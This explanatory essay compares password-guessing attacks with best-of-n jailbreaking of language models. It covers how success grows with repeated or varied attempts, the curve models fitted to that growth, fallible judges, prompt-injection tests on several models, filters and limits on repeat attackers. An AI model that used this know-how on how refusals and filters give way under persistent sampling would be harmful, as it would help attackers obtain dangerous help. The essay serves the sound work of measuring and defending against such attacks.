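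Anthropic has published success rates by number of attempts for a different attack, *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for a user. VentureBeat took the figures from the document Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. So the attempts must have been far from independent, or some cases must have been much harder than others. With the safeguards on, 57.1% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without the safeguards.

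*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) gives evidence that p is small but not zero for some of the most resistant models. It used automated attacks and counted a reply as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. It found 1,315 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5. Successful attacks worked within their first one or two steps, so persisting for longer added little in these attacks.

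The research organisation FAR.AI measured the search budget in money instead of attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of the four models tested that July, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could be made to give such help for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks.

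None of these tests repeats the 2024 experiment on a current model, and their results can't be combined into one curve. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety testing, explains that single attempts, repeated attempts and conversations over several turns measure different quantities. The growth also depends on how the attempts are related, so near-copies of one prompt, independent random variations and prompts adapted to earlier replies each produce a different curve.

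### Which curve does the growth follow?

A tester who can make only 100 attempts per request may need to know what would happen after 10,000. The answer depends mainly on the requests with a tiny p, and 100 attempts show very little about those. A request that fails all 100 times could have a p of 1% or zero. Any forecast therefore has to assume something about how p is distributed among the hardest requests, and three papers from 2026 make different assumptions.

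The first is *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, by Mingqian Feng and colleagues. It assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one with two parameters, α and β. The density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), so near zero it has just the shape that produces a power law. For large N:

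ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^−α

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The bracket does not change with N, so α alone sets the speed of growth. The researchers forecast by estimating α from the number of successes for each request and starting from the success rate they have already measured. For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts divides the 40% that still fail by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. That leaves 16% failing, so the forecast success rate for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

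Feng and colleagues tested this on the 159 HarmBench requests with two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three kinds of attack and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true p, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that any request that failed all 100 times will never succeed, so its forecasts are too low.

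The largest of the twelve errors was six points, for random surface changes on GPT-4.1-mini, where the forecast was 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. On the same model, this attack succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A ranking of attacks based on single attempts can therefore be reversed for an attacker who keeps trying.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that a power law was not always enough. When they sampled replies to harmful requests without any added text, success grew slowly, as a power law predicts. When they added text designed to weaken the model's refusals, the share of requests still unanswered after k attempts could fall much faster:

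1 − ASR@k ≈ C × k^−ν × e^−μk

C, ν and μ are constants. The new factor, e^−μk, is exponential and dominates as k grows. Halder and colleagues explain it by a lower limit on p. If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. But if the added text raises p to at least 5% for every request, at most 0.6% of requests remain unanswered after 100 attempts.

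Their experiments covered Llama and OLMo models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), according to the abstract of the full paper. The change was clear for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but a stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law even with the added text.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed exponent and the usual interpretation of the exponential. Biroli models each refusal as a barrier that a reply must cross by chance, and the barrier's height varies between requests. In this model p roughly follows a *log-normal* distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Very hard requests therefore become rare faster than they would under any power law.

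Under a power law, the proportion of requests below a given p that are also below a tenth of it would be the same at every level. In Biroli's fit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the proportion is 19% for requests below the median p of about 1.2%, but only 2% for requests below 0.036%. Because the proportion shrinks, an attacker's progress through the remaining requests speeds up.

Biroli tested this idea on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using harmful requests from another public set, AdvBench. The main experiments used 400 requests and two Qwen models. He fitted the curve to 100 random variations of each request and then ran a separate test with 10,000. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred and showed no sign of leveling off. Doubling the attempts reduces the number of unanswered requests by 7% at an exponent of 0.1 and by 75% at an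 exponent of 2.

His forecasts of the share still unanswered at up to 10,000 attempts were off by a factor of about 1.2 for both Qwen models. The Beta forecasts were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. A plain power law did worse, with errors by factors of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and on how strictly he judged the replies.

These results are compatible with the small errors that Feng and colleagues reported, because the two papers measure error differently. If 0.1% of requests remain unanswered and a forecast gives 0.2%, the forecast is wrong by a factor of two but by only 0.1 percentage points. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and their accuracy differed only once the unanswered share had fallen below 0.1%. The Beta model may be good enough for predicting whether success after 1,000 attempts will be nearer 60% or 90%. The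 choice of method matters more for predicting how many attempts the last few requests will take.

Biroli attributes the exponential to the size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the others have succeeded, the average follows that request's exponential, as in the example with three requests. In his data, the curve departed from the forecast at about the number of attempts needed for the hardest request to succeed. When he repeated the analysis on random subsets of the requests, the curve departed earlier for smaller subsets. A true lower limit on p would not depend on the number of requests in the test.

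This is good evidence for random variations on small open models, but it doesn't settle whether Halder and colleagues were wrong. They saw the exponential after adding text designed to weaken refusals, and Biroli says his model doesn't describe attacks that build such text step by step. Repeating their experiment with larger and larger sets of requests would distinguish the two explanations. If the exponential still began at the same number of attempts, the added text would really have removed the hardest requests.

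### Who decides what counts as a success?

A password guesser knows when a guess is right, because the hashes match. Someone has to judge whether a model's reply is harmful, and with thousands of replies that is usually another program. Nguyen and colleagues showed how much depends on this choice. They asked Llama 2-7B, an old and small model, 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, 100 times each, without changing a word. Three automatic methods scored the replies:

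| Scoring method | Success with one reply per request | Success with 100 replies per request |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Language model as judge | 0% | 50% |

Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of typical refusal phrases, so it accepts replies that are incoherent or off the subject. The researchers found incoherent replies that merely contained words from the request. The language model used as a judge, Qwen3-30B, checked whether the reply refused and how specific and convincing it was. One of the researchers also read through the replies informally, without fixed criteria, and about 42% of the requests seemed to have succeeded. This reading agreed well with the model judge on individual cases.

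Even 42% is a large change from zero, and it came from repetition alone. The two results are compatible, because if the average p were 1%, a test with one reply to each of 50 requests would find nothing harmful about 60% of the time.

Repetition magnifies a judge's mistakes just as it magnifies a model's. A judge that wrongly flags one in 100 harmless replies as harmful will flag at least one of 100 harmless replies 63% of the time. Over 10,000 replies, even an error rate of one in 1,000 makes a false success almost certain. A judge accurate enough to test single replies can therefore be useless for a best-of-n test.

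This is why Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged reply by hand, but their procedure could also undercount successes. They normally stopped trying a request once the grader flagged a reply. If they then rejected that reply, the request counted as a failure, although a later attempt might have succeeded. They believe this explains why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened after many attempts, as if some requests were impossible.

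Two judges can disagree widely even when both are language models trained or instructed for the task. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, random changes succeeded on 97.6% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct within 1,000 attempts according to one judge, and on 88.0% according to the other. Biroli found a larger relative gap on a single set of replies, where Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the HarmBench judge flagged 0.3%. In a blind check of 500 replies, human review confirmed 14% of those Granite Guardian had flagged and 79% of those the HarmBench judge had flagged.

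Biroli's main results use the more lenient judge, so most of the replies counted as successes were probably harmless. He repeated the analysis with the HarmBench labels, and again with only the replies that both judges flagged. The values of p fell, and up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded. The log-normal curve still predicted the share of unanswered requests to within a factor of about 1.2, so the argument about the curve's shape depends less on the choice of judge than any particular success rate does.

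## Where does the comparison hold, and where does the prompt break it?

The 1994 attack on passwords and the best-of-n attack on language models look alike because one argument seems to fit both:

1. A program picks its outputs at random, and some outputs are more likely than others.
2. The attacker can make only a limited number of attempts.
3. Any success satisfies the attacker.
4. Therefore, a figure for the total number of outputs, or for the average attempt, makes the system look safer than it is.

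Both programs choose outputs at random, and some outputs are more likely than others. Whether the rest of the comparison holds depends on what the attacker wants, how the attacker picks and checks attempts, and who controls the probabilities.

### Limited attempts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how easily researchers overlook the number of attempts behind a success rate. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an established rival. But it drew 392 replies to each request and kept the one that a scoring program rated highest, while the rival drew only one. If each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent attempts would succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to judging one medical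 treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues on Vicuna-7B, one attack led another by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 replies per request and the other could use only one. When each could use at most five, the first attack trailed by 50 points. Lowering its limit also changed how the first attack searched, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

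### Any success will do

Ganesan wrote that the attacker "cannot choose which accounts to compromise", but that this often doesn't matter because any account will do. The closest equivalent for a language model is an attacker who has a list of harmful requests and would accept an answer to any of them.

Suppose the list has ten requests. One has a p of 10%, and the other nine have a p of 0.01%, so the average attempt succeeds about 1% of the time. After 100 attempts at each request, the chances are:

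| What the attacker wants | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| An answer to any of the ten requests | almost 100% |
| An answer to a request picked at random from the list | 11% |
| An answer to one chosen hard request | 1% |

As in 1994, the attacker who will accept any target gains most, and an average success rate of 1% per attempt doesn't show this. An easy request succeeds after few attempts, like the accounts whose passwords came from the buckets the generator used most often, while a particular hard request may take thousands.

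Real requests do differ this much, as Hughes and colleagues found that the number of attempts needed could vary by several orders of magnitude from one request to another. They also ranked the requests by difficulty. Rankings from separate runs on GPT-4o-mini had rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. Rankings from different models usually correlated at 0.6 to 0.8, so the same requests tend to be hard for all of them. The ranking for one model with an additional defence, called circuit breaking, correlated less with the others, at 0.3 to 0.5.

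The password case has no such stable order. Before the attack, every user of the federal generator had the same 5% chance of a password from the best bucket, so which users were exposed depended only on chance. Much of the difference between requests exists before anyone makes an attempt.

Harmful answers are also less interchangeable than accounts. Any account on a shared computer may let an intruder in, but an answer about one subject is of little use to someone who wanted another. The chance of opening at least one account was therefore a realistic measure of the danger in 1994, whereas many people who attack a language model will want an answer to one particular request.

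### Likely passwords and unlikely answers

Even if the prompt never changes, the two attackers need opposite kinds of output. The password attacker looks for the most likely words, while someone who repeats a request that a model normally refuses has to wait for an output rarer than the usual refusal.

Concentration therefore has opposite effects. Suppose a program produces one output 99% of the time and each of 100 others 0.01% of the time. As a password generator, it is nearly useless, because one guess will usually open an account. As a language model whose common output is a refusal and whose other outputs are harmful, it is fairly safe against a single attempt. Making all 101 outputs equally likely reverses the result:

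| | One output has 99% of the probability | All 101 outputs are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| First guess at a password succeeds | 99% | 1% |
| First reply is harmful | 1% | 99% |

Gasser's remedy, an even distribution, would make a language model far less safe, because its developers want as much probability as possible on safe replies. The repeated passwords and invented package names described earlier are closer modern parallels to the 1994 attack, because the danger in those cases comes from a model's common outputs.

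Chouldechova and colleagues measured what happens when a model's distribution becomes more even. They put 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models and drew 49 replies to each request under each of 49 decoder settings. The success rate for single replies stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success per reply for many requests, but raised it for others from almost zero to a small value, which is enough over 49 attempts. Two settings with the same success rate for single replies can therefore offer very different protection against repeated attempts.

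Differences between requests also work against the attacker, because for a given average p they reduce the share of requests that an attacker can unlock. In the list of ten, 11% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, compared with 64% if they all had the same p. By contrast, for a given number of passwords, an uneven distribution can only help an attacker who guesses in the best order.

### Choosing and checking attempts

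The password attacker can list guesses in order of probability and cross off each failure, while the best-of-n attacker samples replies at random, and a refusal doesn't eliminate any reply from later draws. Even when the attacker varies the prompt, there is no known order in which to try the variations. Hughes and colleagues looked for features that separated successful variations from failures and found no significant relationship with the content of the request. The language models they tested also failed to distinguish the two groups. In 1994, by contrast, Ganesan could sort a sample of passwords into buckets and see which buckets to search first.

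Checking is different too, because a hash comparison is exact, while the judge of a reply can be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of a fallible judge on a single-attempt success rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. For a hash comparison, TPR is 1 and FPR is practically zero, so the measured rate equals the true one. A judge of language-model replies can give misleading rates even when its overall accuracy is the same for every model. In one of their examples, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Because it makes different kinds of mistake on the two models, the measured rate is 60% for one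 and 46% for the other.

Nguyen and colleagues show how an attack can falsely appear to succeed. An attack that translated requests into less widely spoken languages scored 96.0% under keyword matching but 2.7% under a language-model judge. Of the 50 final replies they examined from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

A judge may give different verdicts on the same reply. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted a prompt as successful only if a judge returned a harmful verdict ten times in a row. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict, across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The drop disappeared when they made the judge deterministic, so they attributed it to random verdicts. A borderline reply that a judge calls harmful half the time would pass all ten checks only once in 1,024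 attempts. They tested only ten prompts, but the attacks ranked in the same order under the stricter rule.

An attacker can read the replies instead of relying on an automatic judge, but this works only if they can recognise a correct answer. Unlike a password guesser, an attacker who asks because they don't know the subject may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

### The attacker supplies the prompt

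The attacker in 1994 could not change the generator's probabilities, so Gasser could calculate a fixed probability for "fish". A language model's probabilities depend on the prompt, which the attacker writes. This is like letting the password attacker alter the generator's tables before every draw, without knowing what the change would do.

 

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng and colleagues split each attempt into three steps: the attacker samples a prompt, the model samples a reply, and a judge rates the reply. A measured success rate depends on all three. They warn that their fitted parameters describe one set of requests under one combination of attacker, model and judge, and are not universal constants. Any estimate of how likely a harmful reply is must therefore specify who is asking and how.

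### Two budgets

Once the prompt can vary, "100 attempts" could mean 100 replies to one prompt, one reply to each of 100 prompts, or something in between. Biroli therefore uses two budgets: N, the number of random variants of a request, and M, the number of replies to each variant. If p is the chance that one reply to a given variant is harmful, all M replies to that variant fail with probability (1 − p)^M. Averaging over the variants gives the chance that a randomly drawn variant fails completely, and raising this to the power N gives the chance that all N variants fail. The share of requests that succeed is then

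ASR@(N, M) = average over requests of { 1 − [average over variants of (1 − p)^M]^N }

When M is 1, this reduces to the ordinary attack success rate at N.

A small example shows why one number is not enough. Take a single request for which the average p over all variants is 2%, and draw 100 replies. The average could arise in three ways:

| Variants × replies to each | Every variant has a p of 2% | One variant in ten has a p of 20%, the rest zero | One variant in 50 always works, the rest never |
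|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 10 × 10 | 87% | 61% | 18% |
| 1 × 100 | 87% | 10% | 2% |

When the attacker uses a new variant for each try, only the average p matters, so the first row is the same throughout. An attacker who reuses a single variant can succeed only if it is one of the few that can work; otherwise, the other 99 replies add nothing. The 1994 attack has no equivalent of this difference because the attacker had no prompt to vary.

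To describe how p varies, Biroli proposes the formula

p = e^(−α − η/T)

with an upper limit of 1. Here α (unrelated to the α in the formula for judges) is a resistance that belongs to the request, η is an additional resistance that changes from variant to variant, and T is the temperature. A variant with no additional resistance has a p of e^(−α), the highest that the request allows. For each of two Qwen models, Biroli drew 300 replies to each of 100 variants of 400 requests, or 12 million replies in all. A version of the formula with five fitted numbers reproduced the measured success rates to within 3.6 percentage points on average. Fitting each request separately, which took 800 numbers, was hardly better, at 3.4 points.

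The fitted numbers show that models with similar averages can differ greatly in how much the variant matters. For a request with the median values of both kinds of resistance, they imply:

| Model | Average p over all variants | p of the most favourable variants |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | about 8% | about 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | about 5% | about 7% |

On Gemma, almost all variants work about equally well, as in the first column of the earlier example, while on Llama most do little and a few do a great deal. The averages are similar partly because Biroli adjusted the size of the random changes for each model. These changes were mostly to the numbers that represent the words inside the model, which only someone running the model can alter. However, a check with changes to the text itself supported the same general form.

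The formula can't hold at a temperature of zero. As T approaches zero, η/T grows without limit and p falls to zero, which implies that no variant would succeed. Biroli tested temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5, where the formula predicted the results well, but earlier experiments from 2024 had found many successes at zero.

### What varying the prompt achieved in 2024

Hughes and colleagues tried each request 500 times with the same text and 500 times with random surface changes made each time. At a temperature of 1, the varied prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests, depending on the model. When they presented the requests as images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful replies to varied images but none to 500 repetitions of an unchanged image.

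At a temperature of zero, repeating the same text brought almost no improvement over 500 attempts, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A decoder that always takes the most likely token should give the same output each time, apart from small differences in rounding. But varied prompts still worked. After 10,000 varied attempts, the success rate at zero was only 0.7 percentage points lower than at a temperature of 1 for Claude 3 Opus, and 27.7 points lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop among the text models. This matches the last column of the two-budget example, where each variant either works or doesn't, so repeating one doesn't help but trying a new one may.

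These results show that a concentrated output distribution can give only limited protection. Even if a model always refuses one prompt, its most likely reply to a slightly different prompt may be harmful.

However, the gap between varying a prompt and repeating it depends on the conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with the decoder spreading probability more evenly than usual. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best reached 88% and most stayed below 60%, though that study used a different judge. Many of the 160 requests were also mild, and a single attempt had succeeded on 31% of them in the earlier study. Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that researchers should compare any new attack with plain repetition before crediting its success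 to the prompt.

### Does a success keep working?

A guessed password works every time until someone changes it. Hughes and colleagues tested whether successful prompts are as reliable by resending each one 100 times. At a temperature of 1, the average share of harmful replies ranged from 14.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At a temperature of 0, the averages were slightly higher, from 15.0% to 51.7%, but individual prompts tended to work either nearly always or hardly ever.

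These rates are low for a password but high for a best-of-n attack. A variant with twice the p is twice as likely to produce a success, so successful prompts come disproportionately from the most effective variants. For a given request, the expected repeat rate is

average of p² ÷ average of p

where both averages run over the variants. If every variant has a p of 2%, a successful prompt works again 2% of the time. If one variant in ten has a p of 20% and the rest have none, it works again 20% of the time, although the average p is still 2%. With Biroli's fitted numbers, the expected repeat rate for the typical request is about 33% on Llama and 5% on Gemma.

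The measured rates therefore suggest that a few variants accounted for much of the success in 2024. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 78% of the requests that eventually succeeded took more than 100 attempts. If all variants of a request had been equally effective, p would have been around 1% or less for most of those requests, and so would the repeat rate, but the measured repeat rate was 14.9%.

Refusals are not fully repeatable either. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing with one reply per prompt misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and that behaviour was most stable at a temperature of zero. It recommends at least three replies per prompt, which agreed with the fuller test 95% of the time. Three replies may show how a model usually responds, but they are a poor guide to whether an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. If the model complies with a prompt 1% of the time, all three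 replies will be refusals 97% of the time.

An unreliable prompt can still do harm, because the attacker keeps the harmful reply and may need nothing more. A password has to keep working because its value lies in the access it gives later. Low repeatability matters more to an attacker who needs a series of answers or wants to share the prompt with others.

The two attacks compare as follows:

| Feature | Password attack of 1994 | Best-of-n attack | Match? |
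|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uneven outputs | yes | yes | yes |
| Limited attempts | yes | yes | yes |
| Any success will do | any account | any harmful reply, but often to one chosen request | partly |
| Output the attacker needs | a likely one | an unlikely one | opposite |
| Effect of concentration | helps the attacker | helps the defender if it falls on refusals | opposite |
| Order of attempts | likeliest first | random | no |
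| Check on success | exact | fallible judge | no |
| Control of the distribution | fixed before the attack | attacker changes it through the prompt | no |
| After a success | password works until changed | prompt worked again 15% to 46% of the time in 2024 | no |

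## What limits a bounded search in each case?

A defender can stop a bounded search by changing how likely each output is, making each try take more computation, or allowing fewer tries. Ganesan's 1998 patent combines these in one rule for any-account attacks on passwords: K/N should be larger than E × T. K/N is roughly the number of guesses an attacker needs to open one of N accounts when K passwords are equally likely, E is the number of guesses the attacker can make per second, and T is the number of seconds available. For 5.7 billion passwords and 100 users, K/N is 57 million. An attacker who can test ten billion fast hashes per second makes that many guesses in about 6 milliseconds.

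Developers of language models have similar options:

| What the remedy changes | Passwords | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each output | even generators, rejection of common passwords | safety training, standing instructions, filters |
| Cost of each try | slow hashing | price of each reply |
| Number of tries | locking an account after repeated failures | limits and bans |

### Generators without small buckets

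As a quick fix, Ganesan suggested in 1994 replacing pronounceable passwords with random strings. These are all equally likely, but people tend to write them down. The generator he later patented keeps passwords pronounceable. It starts with a pair of letters and adds one letter at a time from those that can follow the last two, each equally likely to be chosen. It rejects any letter that would create a pair with too few possible continuations.

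This threshold would have fixed the toy generator described earlier, which began half its words with k although only one of its ten possible words starts with that letter. If the program required at least two continuations, it would never use k. It would lose that one word, and the best first guess would succeed 11% of the time instead of 50%.

Words from the patented generator are still not all equally likely. A word is more likely if its pairs have few continuations, even when they all pass the threshold. Some versions also redraw only the rejected letter, one of the two causes of unevenness that Gasser found in 1975. Gasser's own version that makes all words equally likely has neither problem.

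Goldberg, of the password manager 1Password, described a simpler design in the forum thread *good old pronounceable password generator*. 1Password had offered a generator based on the federal standard until a few years earlier. The experimental replacement drew three syllables with equal probability from a list of 10,129 and separated them with random digits, as in "yip5kurt7yoth". The digits mark where each syllable ends, so each password can be generated in only one way. Solar Designer suspected that pwgen used overlapping blocks, which would let it generate the same password in more than one way.

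This gives about 104 trillion equally likely passwords. An attacker making 18 million guesses would have about one chance in 58,000 of opening at least one of 100 accounts, compared with 99.4% for the federal standard. Much of the improvement comes from having 18,000 times as many possible passwords. Because they are all equally likely, an attacker also gains nothing by trying some before others. However, syllables differ in length, so users can't ask for a password of exactly 12 characters.

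### Slower guesses and locked accounts

Testing the 18 million words of the r bucket on 100 separately salted accounts takes 1.8 billion hashes. A machine that computes ten billion fast hashes per second finishes in under a fifth of a second. If each hash instead takes that machine a tenth of a second, the search takes 5.7 years, or about two days on 1,000 such machines. Slow hashing slows every guess equally, so for the same amount of work the attacker still opens 16 times as many accounts as they would against an even generator.

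NIST also recommends processing each hash again with a secret key stored separately from the password file. A thief who has the file but not the key can't check guesses offline.

Ganesan treated password expiry as a limit on the attacker's time, since half of the stolen passwords would probably have been changed by halfway through the expiry period. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the current US rules, forbid services to require regular changes and make them force a change only when there is evidence that a password is no longer secret. The guidelines also require at least 15 characters when a password is the only proof of identity, which rules out the eight-letter words of the old standard.

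A service must disable an account's password after at most 100 consecutive failed logins. NIST chose this limit as a compromise between the chance of a correct guess and the trouble of restoring locked accounts. With 100 guesses at a six-digit code, an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

On a system with 100 accounts, this limit allows 10,000 guesses in total. If no eight-letter word from Gasser's original generator is more likely than "queshquo", those guesses have at most about one chance in 4,600 of opening any account. The limit protects people who choose their own passwords much less. Ten guesses per account would have opened 1.8% of the Yahoo! accounts that Bonneau studied.

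NIST therefore combines the limit on guesses with the third of Ganesan's 1994 suggestions, a check when the user sets the password. The service must reject any new password that appears on a list of common, expected or stolen ones. The list should cover what an attacker is likely to guess before reaching the limit, and NIST sees little benefit in making it much longer. The check removes the most likely passwords, and the limit stops the attacker from getting far into the rest.

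### Lowering the chance of a harmful reply

Lowering p, the chance that one attempt gets a harmful answer, is the language-model equivalent of changing the password generator. Safety training lowers p, but Nguyen and colleagues concluded from tests with repeated requests that it may amount to "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

Developers can also lower p with standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) gives results for harmful requests in 16 subject areas and seven languages. Without standing instructions, 5.33% of replies gave some help with the harm. With the instructions used in Anthropic's chat app, the share was 0.47%, about one eleventh as much. Both tests left out the filters that Anthropic adds in normal use, and the grading was deliberately strict.

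When p is small, an attacker facing a tenfold cut in p needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. The benefit within a fixed budget depends on how large the budget is:

| Attempts | Chance of success if p is 1% | Chance of success if p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

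If each of 10,000 independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^10,000. Keeping that chance to at most 5% requires a p of no more than about five in a million.

Reducing p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, helps less across many requests of different difficulty. If a developer cuts p to a hundredth of its value for every request, 10,000 attempts succeed about as often as 100 did before. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, this would have lowered the share of requests that succeeded within 10,000 attempts from 78% to 41%.

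### Adding a filter

A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of a model. Anthropic uses a two-stage filter to prevent Fable 5.1 from helping with cyberattacks. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block them. If they are blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

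Suppose a model gives a harmful reply in 1% of attempts, and a filter misses 5% of harmful replies. If their errors are independent, a harmful reply reaches the user in 1% × 5% = 0.05% of attempts. But the calculation should use the filter's miss rate for the harmful replies this model gives under attack. If the wording that misleads the model also misleads the filter, the filter might miss half of those replies, and the combined rate would be 0.5%, ten times as high.

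Repeated attempts also help less if the filter makes the same errors every time. With a combined rate of 0.05% and independent errors on each attempt, an attacker has a 99.3% chance of succeeding within 10,000 attempts. If the filter instead always misses the answers to 5% of requests and always catches the rest, at most 5% of requests ever succeed. Errors that the model and filter share, by contrast, help the attacker.

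Anthropic's tests against prompt injection suggest that errors do overlap. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The tests compared models with and without probes, which are filters that look for hidden instructions:

| Model, with extended reasoning | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Second rate as a share of the first | Scenarios with any success, without and with probes |
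|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% | 40 and 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% | 40 and 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% | 38 and 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% | 36 and 35 |

The fourth column varies between models, so the probes did not miss a fixed share of attacks. Sonnet 5 resisted most attacks without the probes, and the probes stopped few of the rest. Attacks that succeed against Sonnet 5 may also be hard for the probes to recognise, although differences between the models' probes could explain some of the variation.

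The last column barely changes because even a 12.80% success rate is enough for an attacker with 200 attempts. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios.

A filter against one danger can also send requests to a model that is vulnerable to another. In a similar test with a weaker attacker, the filter for cyberattacks sent 95% of Fable 5.1's answered requests to Opus 4.8, an older model, which followed the hidden instructions 9.77% of the time. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but those are not a fair sample, because they are the ones the filter did not flag. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

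The filters also affect ordinary users. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the older model answered about 8% of the tasks in one general test of Fable 5, mostly science questions. Anthropic adjusted the cyber filter for Fable 5.1 to block less defensive security work, but kept a wide safety margin because the new model is more capable.

### Limits on people who keep trying

Slow hashing hinders password guessing with little effect on legitimate users, because each login needs only one hash. Raising the price of each reply from a language model would deter an attacker who needs 10,000 of them, but a legitimate company may need just as many. Making each attempt slower or more expensive is therefore a weaker defence for language models than for passwords.

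Limiting the number of tries is more promising. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts increase an attacker's chance of detection. Suppose the provider bans the attacker after a failed attempt with probability d. The chance that a success comes before the ban is then

p / (p + d × (1 − p))

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1%, an attacker with unlimited time and no risk of a ban succeeds eventually. If each failure carries a 1% risk of a ban, the attacker has a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned. A 10% risk lowers that chance to 1%. A provider that detects attempts well can therefore tolerate a much higher p.

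A login system can count failures exactly, because a password is either right or wrong. A refusal is more ambiguous, since models sometimes refuse harmless requests and people ask about dangerous subjects for good reasons. If a provider banned everyone after 100 refusals, it would also ban some security researchers and doctors. A login limit protects the account under attack by counting every guess, whoever makes it, while a ban applies to the account that sends the requests.

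### What a run of refusals proves

By the *rule of three*, after n straight failures a tester can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. That limit is about 3% after 100 refusals and about 0.3% after 1,000.

At that limit, an attacker making another 100 attempts would succeed 95% of the time. For an attacker with 10,000 attempts, the rule gives:

| Test attempts, all refused | Highest p consistent with the result | Attacker's chance within 10,000 attempts at that p |
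|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 584,000 | 0.0005% | 5% |

To show that an attacker's chance of success is below 5%, a tester needs to make about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker can, and all of them must fail. This figure applies to a single request and assumes that the attacker draws attempts in the same way as the tester.

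Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder covered this result in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

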